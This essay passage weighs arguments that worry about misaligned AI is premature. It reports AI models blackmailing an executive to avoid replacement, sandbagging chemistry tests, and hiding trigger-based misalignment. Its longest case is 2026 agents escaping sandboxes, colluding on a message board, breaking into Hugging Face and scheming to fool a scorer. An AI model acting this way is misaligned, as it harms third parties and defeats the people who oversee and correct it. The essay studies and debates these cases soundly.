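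LeCun hopes to balance such drives with empathy. His paper doesn't explain how to build empathy, so Byrnes imagines one way. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate from 1 to 10 how much each frame shows the robot interacting with people, people enjoying themselves, people nearby, somebody praising the robot, or somebody in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

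In Byrnes's example, the robot then straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin. They are nearby, interacting with it, joyful, grateful and free of pain, so the network rates the scene nearly perfect. The robot might also learn that the network rates films of happy people highly, and edit them until some strange texture scores better than any real person. It would then have a reason to stop people from turning off the film.

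These are thought experiments, and Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. LeCun could add a guardrail against tying people up, but the examples illustrate a more general difficulty. A planner searches for low costs, so it is likely to find situations that the network scores wrongly, especially if it can invent things that weren't in the training videos. The critic, which predicts the cost of future plans, can also be wrong about unfamiliar ones. This problem in LeCun's own proposed design is similar to Bengio's worry about a frozen discriminator.

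Byrnes anticipates the reply that a position paper leaves every detail vague. He answers that nobody would accept this excuse from a scientist who planned to engineer a new intelligent species and had only a few sentences on how to make it care about people. He thinks such a scientist should stop until that problem is solved. LeCun could reasonably say that a design on paper hurts nobody and that early versions would be about as clever as a rat. But he complained in 2019 that there was no hint of a design to discuss. He supplied one in 2022, and Byrnes found a specific problem in it that researchers could start on now.

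*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might fix the problem. JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture) is LeCun's design for the world model, which predicts the important features of a scene rather than every pixel.

### Whether people could check the plans

Ivan Vendrov argues in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* that LeCun's approach would make it much easier to see what a machine intends to do. The machine makes an explicit plan and predicts the results, so engineers could inspect the predictions and block the plan if they include a catastrophe. For example, the coffee robot's plan would contain a prediction that the kitchen door will be locked.

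This works only if people can read the predictions. The world model would represent a locked door as a long list of numbers, and a commenter on Vendrov's essay doubts that these would be easier to interpret than the numbers in other neural networks. Vendrov thinks researchers can probably learn to read them. He adds that a sufficiently powerful machine might learn how the checks work and evade them, and that the machine's parts might not stay separate. If engineers train the parts together, the world model could start to influence decisions as well as make predictions, and inspecting the plan would not reveal this.

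He also expects safety to depend on how the parts behave together, which designers can't fully predict. Developers would therefore need to test extensively, as makers of self-driving cars do. A rule of thumb in computing is that each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so going from 99.9% to 99.999% would cost 100 times as much. Vendrov suspects safety could be even more expensive, and he concludes that developers would need to coordinate so that careless ones couldn't undercut the rest.

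He notes that LeCun's paper asks for guardrails but doesn't specify them. Meta AI's account from the same year also lists unfinished parts, including how to train the critic and how to build the configurator, the module that adjusts all the others for a task. According to the Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to use its world models in factories, robots, wearable devices and health care. Those uses could test "safe by design" much better than arguments about the coffee example. Engineers could, for instance, give a robot an opportunity to cause a harm that no guardrail explicitly covers and see whether the robot causes it.

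### AI with goals or without them

Bengio would rather not give the most capable systems any goals. His proposal, Scientist AI, starts from a system that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, though three years earlier he had no idea how to fix the problem.

LeCun objected the following month, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* quotes his reply at length. According to LeCun, Bengio said that AI should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could bias it in dangerous ways. LeCun answered that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He wanted machines that could only fulfil the goals people give them, within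 guardrails.

A thermometer is useful even though, unlike a thermostat, it doesn't control the temperature. Training gives a predictor the objective of reducing its errors, but this needn't give it any preference about what happens in the world. A doctor could ask it how likely a patient is to recover with each of three drugs and then choose the drug herself. LeCun's objection is stronger if he means somebody has to supply a goal before anything gets done.

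The two designs can also be more alike than the exchange suggests. If a program uses Bengio's predictor to evaluate a thousand plans and automatically carries out the one that best serves some goal, the combined system does much the same thing as LeCun's machine. Bengio seems to recognise this. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the website 80,000 Hours, compared the predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about whether it rains. He asked whether the idea was more compatible with agency than people had realised. Bengio said it was, and that he could have explained it better.

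In the same interview, 80,000 Hours quotes Bengio as saying "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety." He would change the training objective and how developers process the data, and he would not use reinforcement learning to train the predictor. An honest predictor could then estimate whether an agent's next action would do harm, and another program could block the action if the risk was too high. This would help in the case of the scalded child, because the robot would have a separate estimate of the collision risk, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as harm.

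*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that a system can learn what causes what without acting. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often, but taking away their lighters wouldn't protect them. A system that only observes might conclude that lighters cause cancer, while one that experiments can test whether they do. The objection is less serious if the system can learn from experiments people have already done, though it might then be slow to learn about anything new.

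LeCun and Bengio agree that LLMs are unsafe. LeCun says this is because LLMs have no objectives of their own and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. In 2019 he had treated the lack of an objective as a reason not to worry.

### Drives that machines learn from people

Russell now thinks that many real systems, unlike the coffee robot, have drives besides their goal. In November 2026 he told a conference in Delhi that around 2020 the industry had moved from building machines that serve a stated goal to building "imitation humans", according to Hindustan Times' *India’s strategic blueprint, challenging AI’s financial sustainability* (2026). These systems learn from an enormous record of human writing, and Russell argued that they pick up the human aims of surviving, gaining power and avoiding defeat. He cited experiments in which models faced the threat of being switched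 off.

If he is right, the evolutionary argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* doesn't rule out dangerous drives in LLMs. Machines never had to compete for food or mates, but they can learn from the writings of humans, who did. LeCun comes close to granting this when he says that LLMs emulate people, though he concludes that developers should replace LLMs with objective-driven systems. Until they do, his argument that machines will lack human drives applies mainly to machines that are still under development.

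Imitating a drive does not necessarily mean having one. An LLM that writes a convincing speech for Macbeth doesn't want to be king, and developers can train a model to accept correction even though many characters in its training text would refuse. But if an agent with access to a company's computers acts as a frightened employee would, it could copy its files or mislead its managers whether or not it feels fear.

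## Whether existing systems are already misaligned

Researchers can study what an AI agent does, whatever drives it. One version of the prematurity argument holds that nobody can make progress on misalignment until somebody designs an advanced AI. That version fails if today's systems are already misaligned, because researchers then have something to work on. Other versions could survive, since misalignment in a chatbot might be a nuisance that teaches us little about machines cleverer than people, and money spent on alignment research might still do more good elsewhere.

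### Dung's argument

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, argues from faults in existing AI to the danger of advanced AI. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system is misaligned if it doesn't pursue the goals its designers want it to pursue.
2. Bad results alone don't prove misalignment, because a system may pursue the right goal and lack the ability to reach it.
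3. Some current systems produce bad results that a lack of ability can't explain.
4. So some current systems are misaligned.
5. Misalignment in these systems has features that will persist or get worse as AI becomes more capable.
6. So if people build AGI in the next few decades, it may be very hard to align.

Dung takes his idea of a goal from Dennett, so the argument doesn't need machines with desires.

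His two main cases are the boat-racing agent that went in circles to collect points, and the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which often invented facts and would make racist remarks if a user asked it to play a role. He gives three reasons to think that these failures weren't simply due to a lack of ability. Finishing a boat race is easier than finding the exact loop, collisions included, that scores more than winning. Greater ability can also make behaviour worse, since a weaker agent might never have found the loop and would have had to race. And language models often give better answers when prompted differently, which suggests that they already had the ability.

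These reasons are very convincing for the boat but less so for false statements. In one of Dung's examples, ChatGPT insisted that 47 is larger than 64, which looks a lot like being bad at arithmetic. Dung replies that ChatGPT's goal was probably a mix of predicting text and pleasing its raters, and that neither is the same as telling the truth. But he admits in a footnote that alignment and ability sometimes can't be clearly separated.

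Step 4 needs only one clear case, and the boat provides it. But a boat going in circles is not worrying in itself, so the argument depends mostly on step 5. Dung draws five lessons from his cases: misalignment is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect; it is hard to remedy; it doesn't depend on one training method; it makes systems less useful; and developers should expect some degree of it by default, at least when they use machine learning.

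The last lesson has the weakest support. Dung chose his cases because they had gone wrong, so we can't infer from them how often systems turn out right. The claim about remedies is also dated, since current chatbots seldom get a comparison like 47 and 64 wrong. Dung grants that two cases can't cover the whole subject and that later research may find exceptions.

### Experiments on language models

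*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated areas. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without saying so. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

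As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same kind of insecure code, but with the user saying he needed it for a class on computer security. That copy did not become misaligned. The code itself therefore didn't cause the misalignment, which presumably came from what the original examples implied about an assistant that slips security holes into people's programs. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the request included that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found very little wrong.

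Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the cause in the training process. They varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, and found no strong example of this. The damage was uneven across questions, and a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, developers might be able to find weak spots in advance, which counts a little against Dung's first lesson.

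None of this shows that the models people use every day are misaligned, because the researchers produced the fault deliberately. OpenAI researchers also reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to bring such a model back to normal. But the experiments do show that engineers can't always predict what a model will learn from its training. The model was trained on examples of bad code, and it also learned to say that it would like to enslave people.

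Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 models from several developers behave when they can take actions. In its best-known test, a model managed the email of a fictional company and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80%. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's.

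The researchers had designed the story so that the model had almost no other way to protect its goal, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The models may have just been acting out a thriller, though another version of the experiment gives some evidence against this. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that this was a test. If the models were only playing a part, we might expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. Still, what a model writes about its situation is weak evidence about what drives it.

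Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, tried to train away this sort of behaviour. In one of their tests, OpenAI's model o3 came across a document saying that the company wouldn't release a model that did too well at chemistry, and then sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. The researchers trained o3 to consider a set of rules against hidden actions before doing anything. Across 26 kinds of test, its rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

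LeCun could fairly call this thirtyfold improvement an example of the trial and error he recommends. But the models often noted in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness by itself made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is checking, though the researchers couldn't say how much.

### What a chimpanzee can teach

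In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the subject.

In a famous story from ape research, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Some people took this as a new word for swan, but she may have just seen some water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what his teachers had just signed.

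Summerfield and colleagues say the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too heavily on anecdote and description, and never worked out a strong theory of what they were looking for. They think AI researchers risk doing the same. They want the research to continue with more rigour, and they don't claim that there is nothing to find.

The experiments I have described answer the complaint about anecdotes reasonably well.

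Betley's team, Anthropic and Apollo all counted results over many runs, and two of them compared those results with controls that changed one or two things at a time, whereas Washoe's signing at a swan was a single event. Dung's definition also doesn't require human traits, only that describing a system as having a goal helps people predict what it does.

The complaint about theory is harder to answer. The blackmail test shows which changes to the story make a model more likely to threaten somebody, but it doesn't show whether the model has a lasting goal of staying in service or is completing a familiar plot about a secret and a desperate employee. To find out, researchers would have to change the plot completely and see whether the model still worked towards the same end. "Misaligned" is a safer description of these results than "scheming", because it doesn't imply that the model has a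 lasting goal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident was unscripted. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

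*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study on behalf of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines what happened next. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

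Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the weakness. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. So they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have handed in their flags at the start and passed.

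Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model review 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, as did Fortune (2026) in an early account from July, but under either explanation the agents were trying to cheat.

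The evidence about motives has serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't run the research model, and let the company remove confidential details. According to Fortune (2026), they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the dates OpenAI asked them to examine. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered some of the attackers. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

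Summerfield and colleagues' warning applies here too. Wijk and colleagues write that agents expressed "great excitement" on finding the board, and an agent that writes "OH MY GOD!" is easy to mistake for an excited person. But we can know that the agents broke into another company's servers without interpreting the tone of what they wrote.

### Whether the agents did what people asked

LeCun blames the people who ran the test. In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October 2026, he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He called the year's incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

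Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, had made a similar point in July, five weeks before the detailed reports came out. Quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he denied that the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, although he added that it had cheated. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

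The agents probably bore nobody any malice. Wijk and colleagues found that they often tried to fool automatic checks but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. However, the agents did not do exactly what people had asked. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were attacking them too. The investigators found no agent that had decided the break-in was part of the task.

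Some agents deliberately ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results might help the other agents cheat. It is hard to describe this as doing exactly what somebody asked. These agents don't resemble the coffee robot very well either, since that robot would do almost anything to keep running. However, many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own scores, which weakens the contrast.

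LeCun may be using "asked" more loosely, to mean that the agents did what their training had rewarded. This reading has some support, since OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. But in that case the agents resemble the boat racer, whose designers also rewarded something other than what they wanted, and researchers have called such cases misalignment for years.

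This incident counts as misalignment under all the usual definitions, while clickbait and scam emails count under only some. The agents did things their designers hadn't intended and weren't trying to do what the operator wanted. Unlike the weak translator, they knew the rule they were breaking, and many wrote beforehand that they were exceeding their authority.

The incident was also a security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself while working, but didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before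 the break-in. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

The break-in at Hugging Face would not have happened if the sandbox had contained the agents when they tried to get out, or if the agents had stuck to their task despite the leaks. LeCun can therefore truthfully say that better engineering would have prevented it. But the monitors would have worked by spotting agents that planned to do things they shouldn't, and they would have found none if the agents had been doing exactly what people asked.

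OpenAI also has some evidence that helps LeCun's case. After the incident, it tested how often models attack the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's users get. The way people deploy a model clearly matters. But even a large fall may still leave a few bad agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents misbehaved without these protections and 0.05% with them, ten would still misbehave, and in July one agent was enough to start the main message board.

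Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack accelerated, over 90% soon joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical". When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. They attacked the servers anyway. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

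### Other incidents and a shelved model

LeCun's description fits some other cases better. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic also got into real computer systems during tests, and that all three companies traced the problem to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. At Meta, an outside testing firm had given the model access by mistake, and the model then changed another company's internal systems. If such a model believed the company was part of the exercise, it did what people asked and the mistake was theirs, but if it realised the company was real and carried on, the case is closer to OpenAI's.

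By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These reports show that the July incident wasn't isolated. They can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, which must be enormous.

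In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had said in August that it was developing training to keep models within their task and permissions, but a month later its newest model still had trouble doing so. Dung's claim that misalignment is hard to remedy looks more plausible here than it does for chatbots' arithmetic, although nobody outside the company knows how often the model exceeded its scope. LeCun might still see this as evidence that testing works, since the company found the fault before the model reached customers.

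### From current systems to far more capable ones

Dung begins his argument from today's faults to AGI with two reasons for optimism. Misaligned systems are less useful, so people have less reason to deploy them. More capable systems may also be better at learning from human feedback and at applying what they learned in training to new situations.

LeCun relies on the first of these reasons too. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* quotes him as saying in 2023 that customers and regulators would put "huge pressures" on developers to get rid of unaligned systems. GPT-6.1 Astra supports his argument, but the Hugging Face attack doesn't, because most of the agents ran on a model that had no customers. Market pressure has little effect on a model that stays inside the laboratory, and new, more capable models run there first.

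Dung then gives reasons to expect more trouble. People will find it harder to check a system's work when the system is better at it than they are. If an AI writes a scientific paper that no scientist can fully assess, people may not be able to tell a discovery from an impressive fabrication. More capable systems should also be better at finding gaps between what designers reward and what they want. OpenAI supports this point when it reports that the cheating it sees has become more complex as its models have improved. It illustrates its account of what happened in July with a picture of the boat going in circles. The boat's behavior affected nothing outside its game, but ten years later the same kind of fault led to unauthorized access to another company's servers.

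Dung adds two dangers that he thinks only very capable systems would pose. They might successfully resist correction, which would make their misalignment permanent. They might also understand their own situation well enough to behave until they were powerful enough to stop. He bases these dangers partly on the theory of instrumental goals, which he says he won't evaluate in the paper. His current cases therefore can't show that misalignment would lead to catastrophe. A boat that goes in circles shows that designers can reward the wrong thing, but we can't infer from it whether a superintelligence would let them fix the mistake.

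The newer evidence fills only part of this gap. Models often detect when they are being tested, which shows some understanding of their situation. The agents in July also wrongly inferred how OpenAI would judge them and changed their plans accordingly. But they were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting control over anyone, and some gave up their own runs to help others pass.

Test awareness also makes good behaviour less reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes a certain test. If a misaligned model passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the new model is misaligned from 10% to about 1%. If a misaligned model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. As models get better at recognising tests, a pass will become much weaker evidence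 of safety, though a failure will still be strong evidence of misalignment.

Researchers disagree widely about how much of this carries over to far more capable models. Transformer describes an informal 2021 survey in which some AI safety researchers put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others put it above 95%. Five years of experiments have since produced much more evidence, but no experiment on a current model can settle how a far more capable one will behave.

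LeCun also has reason to discount the evidence because he expects other designs to replace LLMs. Dung anticipates this objection, arguing that misalignment doesn't depend on the training method. His cases include one system that learned by collecting points and another that learned mainly by predicting text. Both were neural networks, however, and he leaves open whether his conclusions extend beyond deep learning. The machines LeCun wants to build would still use deep learning, so that limit doesn't exclude them.

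## What being premature would mean for research priorities and regulation

People who call worry about misaligned AI premature usually want researchers and politicians to concentrate on the harm AI does now, or want governments to hold off on new rules. Neither conclusion follows from AGI being distant alone. Someone could think AGI is a century away and still want rules for agents that break into other companies' servers, or think it is two years away and expect any law passed in a hurry to make things worse.

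### The complaint about distraction

Zador and LeCun wrote in Scientific American in 2019 that fear of a machine takeover draws attention away from AI weapons and lost jobs. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the same argument to a much larger audience in June 2023 at the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto. She and LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Mitchell said such a threat was very unlikely and that talking about it took energy away from real problems.

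About 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and three or four percentage points fewer agreed afterwards. We can learn very little from the change. Some people couldn't load the voting page at the end, and if 12% of each side had changed their minds, support would have fallen from 67% to 63% because more people started out agreeing.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, put the complaint more strongly in October 2026. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind occasional discussion of science fiction, but he thinks it does great harm when it dominates the discussion, as he believes it did within weeks that autumn. He said this was bad for technology, young people and the mindset of whole countries.

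Other critics focus on present harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saying that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. The paper adds that 60 years without any strategic misalignment or self-improving AI should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. This argument was stronger in December 2025 than after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

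All these critics make claims about both how great the danger is and where attention should go. A nurse who leaves a patient to answer a fire alarm has been distracted only if there is no fire. Mitchell's complaint about distraction therefore depends partly on her view that the threat is very unlikely. According to Bristow and colleagues, one of the main disagreements between the two camps is over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and it underlies many of their disputes about funding and urgency.

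### Whether one worry crowds out the other

The claim about attention is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

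Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people rated as more likely than a catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

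One contrary result came from the second experiment, where reading about extinction lowered people's ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this study that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because people answering a questionnaire can worry about two things at once, while a research council has to divide its budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The experiments also measured the effect of five short news items, whereas Jordan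 is complaining about weeks of saturation coverage.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine how the distraction argument applies to institutions. They break it into the premises that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. They find these claims "largely unsupported". For example, they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and they note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophes.

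Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, so he has a stake in the answer. The laws are public record, but they don't show how much more politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and abusive text from training data helps with today's harms, but people worried about an AI takeover may think it does nothing to prevent one.

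The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now can make other existential risks worse. If AI-generated lies destroyed trust in health officials, for example, a later pandemic would be harder to stop. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of doomsday, argues for caring about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps already support many of the same policies.

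There is fairly good evidence that warnings about extinction don't make ordinary people careless about present harms, but much weaker evidence that they don't divert funding from work on those harms. A foundation that moved its grants from bias research to alignment would be an example of one concern displacing the other. Critics could make their argument much stronger by documenting such cases.

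### Why LeCun opposes early rules

LeCun objects to early regulation partly because small companies are less able to afford compliance. Suppose an outside audit costs $2 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on the audit, while one with $10 million would spend 20%. Large companies may welcome a rule they publicly oppose, because it hurts their smaller rivals more.

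LeCun also wants to protect open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Developers can't control downloaded copies, so a law that held them responsible for every later use would make releasing such models very risky. He has argued since 2023 that without open models, a few companies would control the systems through which most people get their information. Jordan says the largest companies also have a commercial reason to want such a law, because he expects businesses to turn to Chinese open models instead of paying OpenAI and Anthropic.

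Legislators could exempt small developers, but they might then miss a dangerous small model. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied only to the largest models, and Swoboda and colleagues report that he objected that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. Rules that cover everyone, however, can put small companies out of business. One way to reduce this conflict is for a public body to audit small developers for free.

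Early rules can also be designed for the wrong technology. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited speeds to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the first motor cars still had to follow a person on foot until 1896.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft regulated AI by use, such as screening job applicants, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one before they passed the Act in 2024. This supports LeCun's claim that it is hard to regulate technology nobody has seen. But legislators could correct the draft partly because they had already started work on it.

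### A treaty on superintelligence

Replying to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama in June 2026, LeCun compared a treaty on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. This comparison is about lost benefits, whereas his earlier one with jets was about safety research. A ban in 1920 would have affected nobody for more than a decade, then deprived the world of fast, safe travel because people had imagined the dangers before they could see the benefits.

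The comparison with jet engines is persuasive only if superintelligence will turn out as well as they did, and the two sides disagree about that. Governments have also banned weapons before anyone used them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind soldiers. Few people now regret either ban. LeCun could fairly answer that those treaties banned specific weapons with little peaceful use, while a superintelligent system might cure diseases.

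Fukuyama argues in Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that superintelligence is unlikely to produce the explosive economic growth its promoters expect, because growth needs many other things besides intelligence. A superintelligent planner could design a railway in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to buy the land and lay the track. If Fukuyama is right, a treaty would mean giving up less growth than LeCun's comparison suggests.

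*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a possible treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, prohibit very large training runs and restrict some research, to give people time to learn how to build AI safely. Scher cites arms-control agreements as precedents but admits that inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous work from harmless work. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that governments would have to enforce a ban strictly, even against countries that rejected it.

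These details weaken the analogy with 1920, which helps LeCun's case. A ban on jet engines would not have affected propeller planes, but Scher's treaty would restrict the computers and research that companies use for ordinary AI. It would therefore burden ordinary AI work from the first day, even if superintelligence were far off.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that companies should improve their models slowly enough for work on alignment, monitoring and security to catch up, which is much less than a ban. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, his reasons were early signs that AI is helping to build better AI, and the year's incidents with runaway agents. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet, "potentially causing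 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". That prediction doesn't require superintelligence, and people will soon be able to check it.

His first proposal is to put independent evaluators inside each leading company. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them. He also wants democratic countries to adopt common safety standards and then coordinate with authoritarian ones such as China, which he admits will be hard.

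Amodei's more general argument, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is that political institutions move slowly. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The lead-time argument therefore applies to law too. The AI Act took about three years to pass, so a government that waits for proof of danger may get its law several generations of models too late.

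LeCun's published answers have been mostly about Amodei. He told Forlini in October 2026 that Amodei was "completely deluded" and later called him "crazy". He blamed "paranoia" inside the laboratories on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. He pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to a founder of one of the movement's main funders. Amodei denies belonging to the movement. The family connection might explain why Amodei came to worry about AI, but it isn't evidence of whether agents will be able to take over the internet.

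LeCun's better argument is that the incidents came from bad engineering, and Jordan largely agrees with him. Jordan told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. But governments license and inspect chemical plants rather than rely on their engineers' judgment. If many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, as LeCun says, that is a good reason to inspect them, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

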